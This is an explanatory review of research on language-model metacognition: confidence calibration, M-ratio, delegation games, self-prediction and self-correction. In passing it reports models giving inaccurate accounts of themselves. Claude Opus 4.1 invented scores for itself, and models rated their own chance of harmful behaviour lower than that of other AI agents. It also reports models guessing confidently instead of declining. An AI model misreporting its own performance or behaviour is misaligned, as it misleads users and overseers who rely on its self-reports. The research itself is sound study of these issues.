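Now suppose that it also rates its confidence in each answer. *Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer, one who used all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce those ratings. If the ratings have a meta-d′ of 1.2, then

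M-ratio = meta-d′/d′ = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8

The model got 77% of the sentences right, but its confidence ratings are only as informative as those expected from an ideal observer that got about 73% right, so some of the evidence that went into the answers did not reach the ratings. An M-ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if the ratings use information that did not affect the answer, such as a clue the model registered only afterwards.

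Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was written or spoken, whether it was positive or negative, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each combination of model and task had at least 10,000 trials, and across these combinations AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral on the written-or-spoken task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on the sentiment task, but a lower AUROC, in line with its lower d′. They chose that pair as an illustration, and it differs in both model and task. When they compared models on the same task, M-ratio and AUROC mostly agreed.

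The M-ratio requires a task with two alternatives to choose between. A question such as "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" offers no such choice, so some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. Cacioli shows that this fails because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Their ratio therefore stays near 1 however well or badly the model monitors itself. Cacioli had used the M-ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew it.

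The replacement measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, or I(correct; confidence)/H(correct). Cacioli applied it to the token probabilities of four small open models from Meta, Mistral and Google, which answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. On the trivia questions, at a temperature of 1, confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty. The four models ranked in the same order on this measure as on AUROC, so there is no sign yet, for open questions, of the conflict that two-choice tasks can produce.

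The signal was useful even though these percentages sound small. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3-8B base model rose from 48% to 74%. Google's Gemma 2, whose confidence was the least informative, gained less, rising from 63% to 80%, but still finished with higher accuracy because it had started higher.

### Why learning to predict text can produce calibration

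A model can become calibrated without self-evaluation, because the first stage of training rewards accurate probabilities. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7 on a large group of two-option questions, but that option is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Using 0.6 across the group instead would reduce the penalty to about 0.673, the lowest that any single value can give. Training that reduces the penalty will therefore tend to remove the overconfidence, if it can find the adjustment.

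Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument of this kind. If scaling all the probabilities above some threshold up or down would lower the penalty, training has not yet reached a minimum. The slope of the penalty under that scaling equals the model's miscalibration at the threshold, so the miscalibration there is zero when the slope is zero.

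A model can produce calibrated token probabilities without representing its uncertainty as uncertainty. We would expect a good predictor of text to produce them, so on their own they are not evidence of metacognitive monitoring.

When an answer runs to several tokens, a model can lower its probability of answering "Paris", in whatever words, only by adjusting from the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it can do this easily only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. They therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated on short answers and full sentences, meaning that the share of answers in the largest group would match how often that group is right. They did not expect calibration after step-by-step reasoning, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

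The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using two sets of mathematical questions and two of factual ones. They sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on the mathematical questions. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more frequent than the next. The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict each Qwen model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

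Calibration over whole answers seems to depend on the model being able to anticipate its own behaviour, which qualifies the claim that calibration needs no information about oneself. But for an easy question, anticipating the answer may amount to little more than working it out, which involves reasoning about the question rather than about the model itself.

Calibration doesn't prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues use the example of birthdays, which follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When a calibrated model doesn't know a birthday, it spreads its probability over the calendar, so the date it samples is usually wrong. To avoid the error, it would have to say "I don't know".

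### How post-training and exams distort it

The argument that learning to predict text makes a model well calibrated applies only to training that scores probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses, so a model can get a higher reward by committing to its best guess than by spreading probability across several answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues isolated the effect more precisely by comparing three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through preference training was significantly miscalibrated.

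Some of this damage is superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked very poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. On a question with two options, that change lowers a confidence of 95% to about 76% without changing which option is more probable. The models had kept much of their information about which answers were doubtful, but their probabilities were too extreme.

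Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, attribute overconfidence in finished models to the tests developers optimise for. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

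"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes that each question should state a confidence target t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For example, if a model is 70% sure and the target is 50%, the penalty is 1 point, so answering earns 0.4 points on average and the model should answer. If the target is 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so answering loses 2 points on average and the model should abstain. A researcher can raise the target and check whether the model becomes more selective, without asking it for a percentage.

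The argument about incentives is sound, but it shows only what would maximise a score, not how much of a particular model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. Preference training could produce some of that overconfidence even if every benchmark changed its rules. The argument does imply that the problem is not a fixed limit of the technology. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

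Models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. It was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly, so it answered roughly 37% wrongly and declined only about 6%. A low rate is not enough to show good monitoring, because a model could achieve it by declining at random, which would also withhold many answers it knew.

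### What models state when asked for a number

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that six models mostly reused a few values when asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas one would expect more variation if the numbers came from a fine-grained estimate. The test used general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its responses, rising to 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did.

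Expected calibration error (ECE) is unreliable when confidence scores cluster around a few values. Most of its bins are then empty or nearly empty, and a small shift in the bin boundaries can move many answers from one bin to another.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. When they told models to choose between 60 and 100, the ratings clustered closer to the top instead of spreading over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, the smallest Qwen model in the main comparison gave ratings clearly outside the range 21% of the time. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual one for all the models, raising the M-ratio of GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. However, Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply to these ratios. The clustering is a simple count that does not depend on the ratios, and it suggests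 that habits with round numbers shape stated confidence, along with whatever information the model has about its answer.

Even so, confidence scores carry some information about which answers are right. The broadest comparison, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), covers 33 models and 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about four times in five. Cacioli ran the models in March and April 2026, so the comparison excludes later releases.

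Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.750, even though models got more of these questions wrong than those in any other group. It was least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). In Cacioli's separate study of token probabilities, science and technology was also the weakest area for all four models. A single model's average can hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

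A higher AUROC in a newer model does not always mean better monitoring. Cacioli took the questions that an older model had got wrong with a stated confidence of at least 70 and checked how its successor handled them. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, but the newer model had learned the answers to 83% of those questions, and its average confidence was still 91 on 32 questions that it newly got wrong. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and average confidence on the mistakes that remained fell from 89 to 81. Only the second change is an improvement in monitoring, and even then the newer model's confidence in its wrong answers was still high.

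A model that states its confidence well also does not necessarily make good decisions about which answers to keep. Twenty of these models had also taken Cacioli's test in which they keep or withdraw each answer, and their scores on the two tests had a rank correlation of zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly everything on that test but had a respectable AUROC of 0.769 when it stated its confidence as a number. The two tests used different questions as well as different response formats, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

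Data-processing errors can produce false findings. For one OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, the program that extracted confidence values failed on 980 of the 1,500 responses and filled in 50 each time. The first version of the atlas therefore gave the model an AUROC of 0.530 and described it as an anomaly. On its genuine responses, it scores 0.800. In the study of token probabilities, the automatic marker rejected many correct answers because they were inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected this, the Mistral model's measured accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and the main result, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, no longer held. Any measure of confidence depends on how answers are marked, and a marker that penalises wordy models will make them look overconfident.

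Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to predict whether it has failed. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their confidence along with six other things, including how much effort the task had taken and how able they were to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best single rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 10 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8 for open ones, on a 100-point scale. Those averages are inflated because the best rating was picked after seeing the results. But adding effort to confidence improved predictions for all the models, and effort ratings were less optimistic than confidence ratings. Effort was most useful on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence did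 better on recall.

### Confidence that does not match the model's own doubt

All the measures so far compare confidence with correctness. Other researchers test whether the uncertainty a model expresses matches its intrinsic uncertainty, regardless of whether its answers are correct. Liu and colleagues call this *faithful calibration*. *Expressed* uncertainty may be a percentage or a phrase such as "it is likely that". Researchers often estimate *intrinsic* uncertainty from how much the model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

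Suppose again that a model says "Canberra" on 70 runs out of 100. If it writes "the capital is definitely Canberra", the statement is true but unfaithful, because the model gives a different answer on the other 30 runs. A model that says "definitely Sydney" on every run is faithful but always wrong. Faithfulness therefore can't replace calibration, but it does test the link between the model's words and its state, and the regulation claim also depends on that link.

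Liu and colleagues report that open and commercial frontier models largely fail to express their intrinsic uncertainty, and that existing methods for improving calibration do not solve the problem. A model can give different answers to the same question across runs and state each with the same confidence. Metacognitive prompting and training that rewards accurate self-assessment both narrow the gap between intrinsic and expressed uncertainty. These results suggest that at least some information about its uncertainty was available to the model but missing from its ordinary responses.

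## Behavioural tests of whether models use knowledge about themselves

A model can have lower confidence in its wrong answers even if it has no information about itself, because some questions are hard for almost everyone. Someone who saw only the questions could guess that a model is more likely to correctly name the capital of France than a nineteenth-century mayor of a small Bolivian town. If the model sets its confidence in the same way, its confidence reflects how hard a question is in general, not how hard it is for that particular model.

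It is difficult to tell whether a model is using knowledge about itself or only about how hard a question is, because language models tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size in pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Knowing whether one model answered a factual question correctly is therefore enough to predict, with about 80% accuracy, whether another did.

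To find knowledge that is specific to a model, some researchers make the model act on its uncertainty in a game. Others ask it to predict its own behaviour, then check whether a different model could have made the same prediction.

### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models with two games adapted from experiments in which animals can decline a test. Neither game uses self-reports, which Ackerman distrusts because models have so much introspective human writing to imitate.

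The Delegate Game begins with a baseline test, in which the model answers every question alone. Ackerman then gives it a prompt containing a record of 50 other questions, from which it can work out how often a simulated teammate was right. For each new question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate. Its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

The model should pass on a question whenever its teammate is more likely to be right. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance is above 60%. In an invented example, the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 60, while the teammate has a 60% chance on every question.

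| Strategy | Expected right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | 54 |
| Pass everything | 60 |
| Pass 60 questions at random | 57.6 |
| Pass the 60 doubtful questions | 72 |

The model has to sort the questions well to gain much. If it passes 45 of the doubtful questions and 15 of the others, the team can expect 63 right answers, only three more than if it had passed everything. The correlation between answering a question rather than passing it and having got it right at baseline would then be about 0.22. Even perfect sorting into the two groups would give a correlation of only 0.59, because the model gets some of its "90%" questions wrong and some of its "30%" questions right.

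Ackerman played the game with 17 models, the newest from August 2025. The questions were graduate-level science problems from the GPQA test and obscure factual questions from the SimpleQA test, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The main measure was a partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing what other variables can explain. These variables included the question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science problems, its difficulty as rated by human experts. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model to estimate what share of college-educated people would get the question right, and removed the influence of that estimate too.

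The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3. Many models had correlations reliably above zero on some of the sets, but few did on all four. Newer models tended to do better, and results did not differ significantly between factual and scientific questions.

Correctness is a demanding test, because a model might act consistently on a signal that poorly predicts whether its answers are correct. Ackerman therefore also compared each model's decisions with the entropy of its baseline answers, which measures how widely it spread its probability over the four options. The best model reached almost 0.5 on this measure. A model cannot use its output probabilities while it is deciding, because it computes them last, but it may have access to an earlier internal signal that varies with them.

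Competition between tokens, a simpler mechanism, could produce the same pattern. In the standard game, the model's next token is either an answer or the letter for "pass". When the model spreads probability over several answers, "pass" may become the most likely token only because no single answer has a high probability. In a control version, the model first produced only its decision to answer or pass, and was shown the question again if it chose to answer. The correlations shrank but generally remained, so token competition probably explains only part of the effect.

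Models often played badly despite having usable information. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the more accurate team member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering rather than passing, and some models were reluctant to pass even to a teammate with a perfect record. An interim report on the same work, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, traces failures on SimpleQA to different causes. GPT-4o answered too readily, Claude 3 Haiku passed too readily, and DeepSeek's model too often replaced right baseline answers with wrong ones. The GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku failures look more like poor control than poor monitoring.

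Surface features of the questions often predicted the models' decisions to answer or pass at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did, and some of these features were misleading. Several models passed more often when a factual question called for a number, although they had been better than average at those questions. The models' explanations of their decisions were also unreliable. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 invented scores for itself on the first 50 questions, giving 22% in a reply where it passed and 64% in another where it answered.

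Ackerman's controls mostly capture what people find hard, but the most serious alternative explanation is that a model recognises what *language models* in general find hard. For example, a question about the patch history of a video game may be easy for a devoted player and hard for every model. If a model passes on such questions for that reason, its decisions will correlate with its errors even after Ackerman has removed the effect of human difficulty, although the model is using no knowledge specific to itself. Adding other models' results as a control would help to rule out this explanation.

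### The Second Chance Game

The Delegate Game tests whether a model can tell that it knows an answer, while the Second Chance Game tests whether it can tell which answer it would give. Ackerman shows the model a question from the baseline test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The prompt omits the earlier answer, so to avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said.

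A model may also change its answer simply because the prompt is different. Ackerman measures this with a neutral version, in which the earlier response "was lost in transmission" and the model should choose again. The score is the extra change as a share of the extra change possible:

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 10% of its answers in the neutral version and 40% in the game, it scores 30/90, or 0.33. Many models scored above zero, but the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Every model changed its answers well below 75% of the time, the rate expected from picking at random among four options.

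Ackerman checked whether models could have raised their scores in cruder ways, such as guessing, choosing an implausible option or making their choices noisier. A model that guessed would be right only at chance level on questions it had previously got wrong. One that chose implausible options would not favour its own second choice from the baseline test. Added noise would increase the entropy of a model's answers. On both multiple-choice sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had scores that none of these strategies could explain. According to the interim report, when GPT-4o changed its answer, it moved to its earlier second choice 73% of the time on the factual questions and 44% of the time on the science ones. Picking at random among the three other options would give 33%. Grok 3 also favoured its second choice, but its answers became noisier.

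These checks do not show that the model treats the rejected answer as its own. If the prompt said that *another student* had answered "What is the capital of Australia?" wrongly, avoiding the most tempting option would still be sensible, and a model could do so by predicting what anyone would be likely to say. Running the game with that wording would show how much the result depends on attributing the wrong answer to the model.

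The pattern of changes also differs from what one would expect of a person. Someone who is certain what they would have said knows which option to avoid, so they should nearly always choose a different one. The models, however, were more likely to change answers they had been unsure about. Ackerman takes this as a sign that if the models simulate their own answers, they do it differently from people. It may also mean that the instruction to change was too weak to override a strong preference.

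### Twenty models on one difficulty scale

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared models with each other to test for individuated metacognition, which they define as a model's ability to judge, question by question and without doing the task, what it in particular can do. They asked 20 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then checked whether the models could answer them.

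Moran and Whiting first ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scales that could account for many correlated judgements. If one model says yes to 80 questions out of 100 and another says yes to only 40 of those 80, the two may be ranking the questions in the same order, with the second having a higher threshold for saying yes. An ordinary correlation would understate this agreement. They used a *tetrachoric* correlation, which assumes that each yes or no comes from comparing a hidden continuous score with a threshold, and estimates how closely the hidden scores of two models agree.

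A single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in these hidden scores on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles that Moran and Whiting asked without the accompanying passages. General knowledge and legal questions also showed a strong shared scale, though a less dominant one. Scores on the mathematics and coding benchmarks did not reduce to one scale, but Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

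Sharing a scale would not matter if it ranked the questions correctly for every model. Moran and Whiting therefore tested whether, when one model predicted that it could answer a question and another predicted that it couldn't, the first did better on that question. They measured this for every pair of models with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. On most benchmarks, even this small effect disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy. A strong model that often predicts success and a weak one that often predicts failure will produce some agreement even if neither model's confidence tracks which questions it can answer.

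MATH, a set of competition problems, seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that persisted among models of similar accuracy. The effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained for reasoning, and the relation was not significant in pairs where both or neither had been. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it in their reasoning trace and then reported the outcome.

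Moran and Whiting set this result aside because their definition excludes solving the problem first. That is reasonable if the aim is to find a feeling of knowing that precedes the work. But a person asked whether they can solve an equation may well try the first few lines, and a model that does so and then answers no has regulated itself effectively. The practical objection to solving the problem first is that a system that chooses between models by asking about their confidence saves little computation if they all solve the problem before replying.

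The shared confidence scale tracked performance less closely than it first appeared to. On SQuAD, a question's position on this scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale for actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which more than 90% of the models agreed, either in their confidence or in their results. The correlation also fell in most other comparisons, but it barely changed on MATH, from 0.36 to 0.34, when they asked models that had succeeded with extra help whether they could have succeeded without it.

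In another test, they asked one representative model the same confidence question 20 times and used its share of yes replies to predict whether it would be right. The pooled judgement of all the models usually predicted this better. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, AUROC was 0.62 from its own replies and 0.75 from the pool. On three of the six benchmarks, the model's own verdict was also less accurate than a simple classifier given the question and counts of features such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning about its confidence. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on marked answers, but its results show that the text contained information missing from the final yes or no.

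The negative result depends on a coarse measure. A single yes-or-no answer at a temperature of zero does not show whether a model leans slightly or strongly towards yes, and could therefore miss small private differences between models. Pooling many judgements also averages out noise, so the pool's advantage does not by itself prove that a model has no private signal.

### Predicting one's own answers

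The best-known positive result comes from an earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a given prompt. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer to "What would be the second character of your response?" was "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out its response or any reasoning.

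They then trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If that record contained everything needed to predict the first model, both models should have predicted it about equally well. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

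In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ordinary responses, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where the model's answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have continued to match the old behaviour.

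Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out "Fuji" internally and then taking its second letter. This would explain why their models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a network cannot compose a whole story before producing its first word. It would also explain why models had no advantage in predicting themselves when the question was whether they would change an answer under pressure from a user. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Even where self-simulation works, it need not involve second-order representation, as Singh and colleagues argued about a similar case.

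*Me, Myself, and π* tests for the same advantage without special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of one's own reply
- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma one would choose after reasoning about it
- identifying which of several similar prompts produced a reply
- writing clues from which a fresh copy of the same model must guess a secret word

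Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on others. Llama 3.3 70B was best at predicting its own words and moral choices, but Grok 4.1 Fast was well ahead at identifying prompts. Absolute scores in the clue game are not very informative because every model scored above 90%.

In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning was closer to its actual conclusion than its immediate answer was. *Me, Myself, and π* treats this as access to the model's longer-term behaviour. But asking the model to predict its considered judgement may simply make it weigh the dilemma more carefully. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, this kind of prompt spread the network's attention more widely over the dilemma's text, which fits that explanation. A useful control would be to ask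 the model to predict what a thoughtful stranger would conclude.

### Reporting preferences and habits

A model that can anticipate its next word may still be unable to say what generally drives its choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and assigned each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features. Macbeth might value high ceilings and dislike floor space, for example. The models learned from 50 example choices by each character and never saw the weights.

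Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the models' actual weights from new choices. These closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models were asked how heavily they weighed each feature, and their reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the accuracy. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result for people, about 0.80.

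This is good evidence that a model can describe a preference it learned only from examples. It does not show that the model has better access to the preference than an outsider, who could recover the weights from the same examples with a simple regression. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. They point out that learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe themselves as choosing that way. The further training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Those preferences are easier to guess from general knowledge, so this part of the experiment needs a comparison with another model's guesses.

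*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own ordinary habits with their actual behaviour, using 12 model configurations that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For example, it measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject, and asked the model to predict those rates. When the model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour. When it was asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Each model's predictions also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

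When the questions described only the general situation, models estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave, and any error tends to be in the model's favour.

Two other studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their responses, and neither model predicted its own responses better than the other model did. The results may differ because each model in the second study had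 learned from the same detailed record of the other's behaviour that the other had, which could make up for a lack of inside access.

### Where the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from asking models to predict different things. To predict the second letter of the next word, a network can compute what it needs while it reads the question. How often a model gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations is not present in any single computation, which Blandfort and Pawar suggest is why training improved such self-predictions only narrowly. Binder's positive result and Blandfort and Pawar's negative one are therefore compatible, and Binder's failures with long outputs also fit this explanation.

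Predicting an answer also differs from predicting whether it is correct, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model. Success at Binder's task therefore implies little about confidence estimation.

The Delegate Game and the factor analysis are harder to reconcile, since both concern whether a model can tell which questions it will get right. They are consistent if models in the Delegate Game mostly picked up on which questions are hard for language models in general, an effect that Ackerman's controls would not have removed. Ashuach and colleagues came closest to testing this, although they trained classifiers on activations instead of observing what models did. On full sets of questions, classifiers using a model's own activations generally predicted its correctness no better than classifiers using another model's. On questions that only one of the two models answered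 correctly, using the model's own activations gave a small advantage for facts, averaging about 0.02 in AUROC, and none for mathematics. Models do seem to have some knowledge specific to themselves about which factual questions they will get right, but so little that a yes-or-no question could easily miss it.

In the invented game above, a model could do well just by recognising which questions are hard for models in general. If it passed the 60 doubtful questions, its team would get 72 right answers even if every other model found the same questions hard. This ability would be much less useful to a company deciding which of two models should handle a question, because the company needs to know where their abilities differ.

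## Experiments on models checking their own answers

A model can reread an answer it has written and may detect a mistake, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, even if it registered no doubt while writing. Many papers call this self-correction, but the term covers experiments that test different abilities.

In the hardest version of these experiments, the researcher asks the model to review its answer and improve it if necessary, without giving it any new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this *intrinsic self-correction* in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model has to notice an error (monitoring) and then try to correct it (control). If the researcher instead passes on outside feedback, such as an error message from a failed software test, the test does the monitoring and the model only has to use the result. Other experiments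 test monitoring alone by asking the model to grade its answer without revising it.

### The arithmetic of revision

Reviewing every answer puts the right ones at risk too. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, k the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Then

new accuracy = a·k + (1 − a)·f

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly (a = 0.80). When it checks its answers, it keeps 95% of the right ones (k = 0.95) and fixes 15% of the wrong ones (f = 0.15). It then loses 4 right answers and fixes only 3 of the 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 0.79. It would have to fix 4 to break even. With the same k and f, a model that started at 0.50 would rise to 0.55, because it has more errors to fix and fewer right answers to lose.

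Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* and measured k and f for 11 models by asking each question a second time. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, even though it kept a larger share of its correct answers than Llama 3 8B did.

Changing the prompt mostly raised either k or f while lowering the other. Averaged over three tests, a prompt that told Llama 3 8B to look for errors raised f from 0.29 to 0.49 but lowered k from 0.91 to 0.68. A prompt that stressed confidence had the opposite effect. This would be expected if the prompts changed how readily the model abandons an answer without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

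Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the formula to repeated rounds. If k and f stay constant, accuracy converges to f/(1 − k + f), whatever its starting value. In the example, this is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, so a model that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.75 and one that starts at 0.50 rises to it. The predicted curves closely matched five rounds of real revision. If k is 1, accuracy tends towards 100%, because the model never loses a right answer and can retry the wrong ones each round.

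### A flaw in the early results

Huang and colleagues found that two 2023 papers reporting large gains from self-correction had used programs that compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched, so the model never changed a correct answer. With the same help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Random guessing would have raised the score to about 88%. The questions have five options, so a model that picked a new option at random each time the program rejected its answer, up to twice, would fix half its errors.

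When Huang and colleagues withheld the correct answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 38.1% after one round of review. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look somewhat relevant, so asking a model to find problems with its answer can lead it to switch to one of them.

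Huang and colleagues raised two other objections that also apply to later work. First, revision uses extra computation, so a fair test compares it with other methods that use the same amount. When copies of one model debated maths problems, producing nine responses to each, their accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for taking the most common of nine independent answers. Second, the request for revision may include requirements that the original prompt left unclear. In one writing task, only the revision request made clear that the text had to include every concept on a list. When Huang and colleagues stated this at the outset, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision reduced that to 75.1%.

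### Training models to revise

These results come from models without specific training in revising their answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to do this. Before this training, the model got 52.6% of competition maths problems right at first and 41.4% after reviewing its answers.

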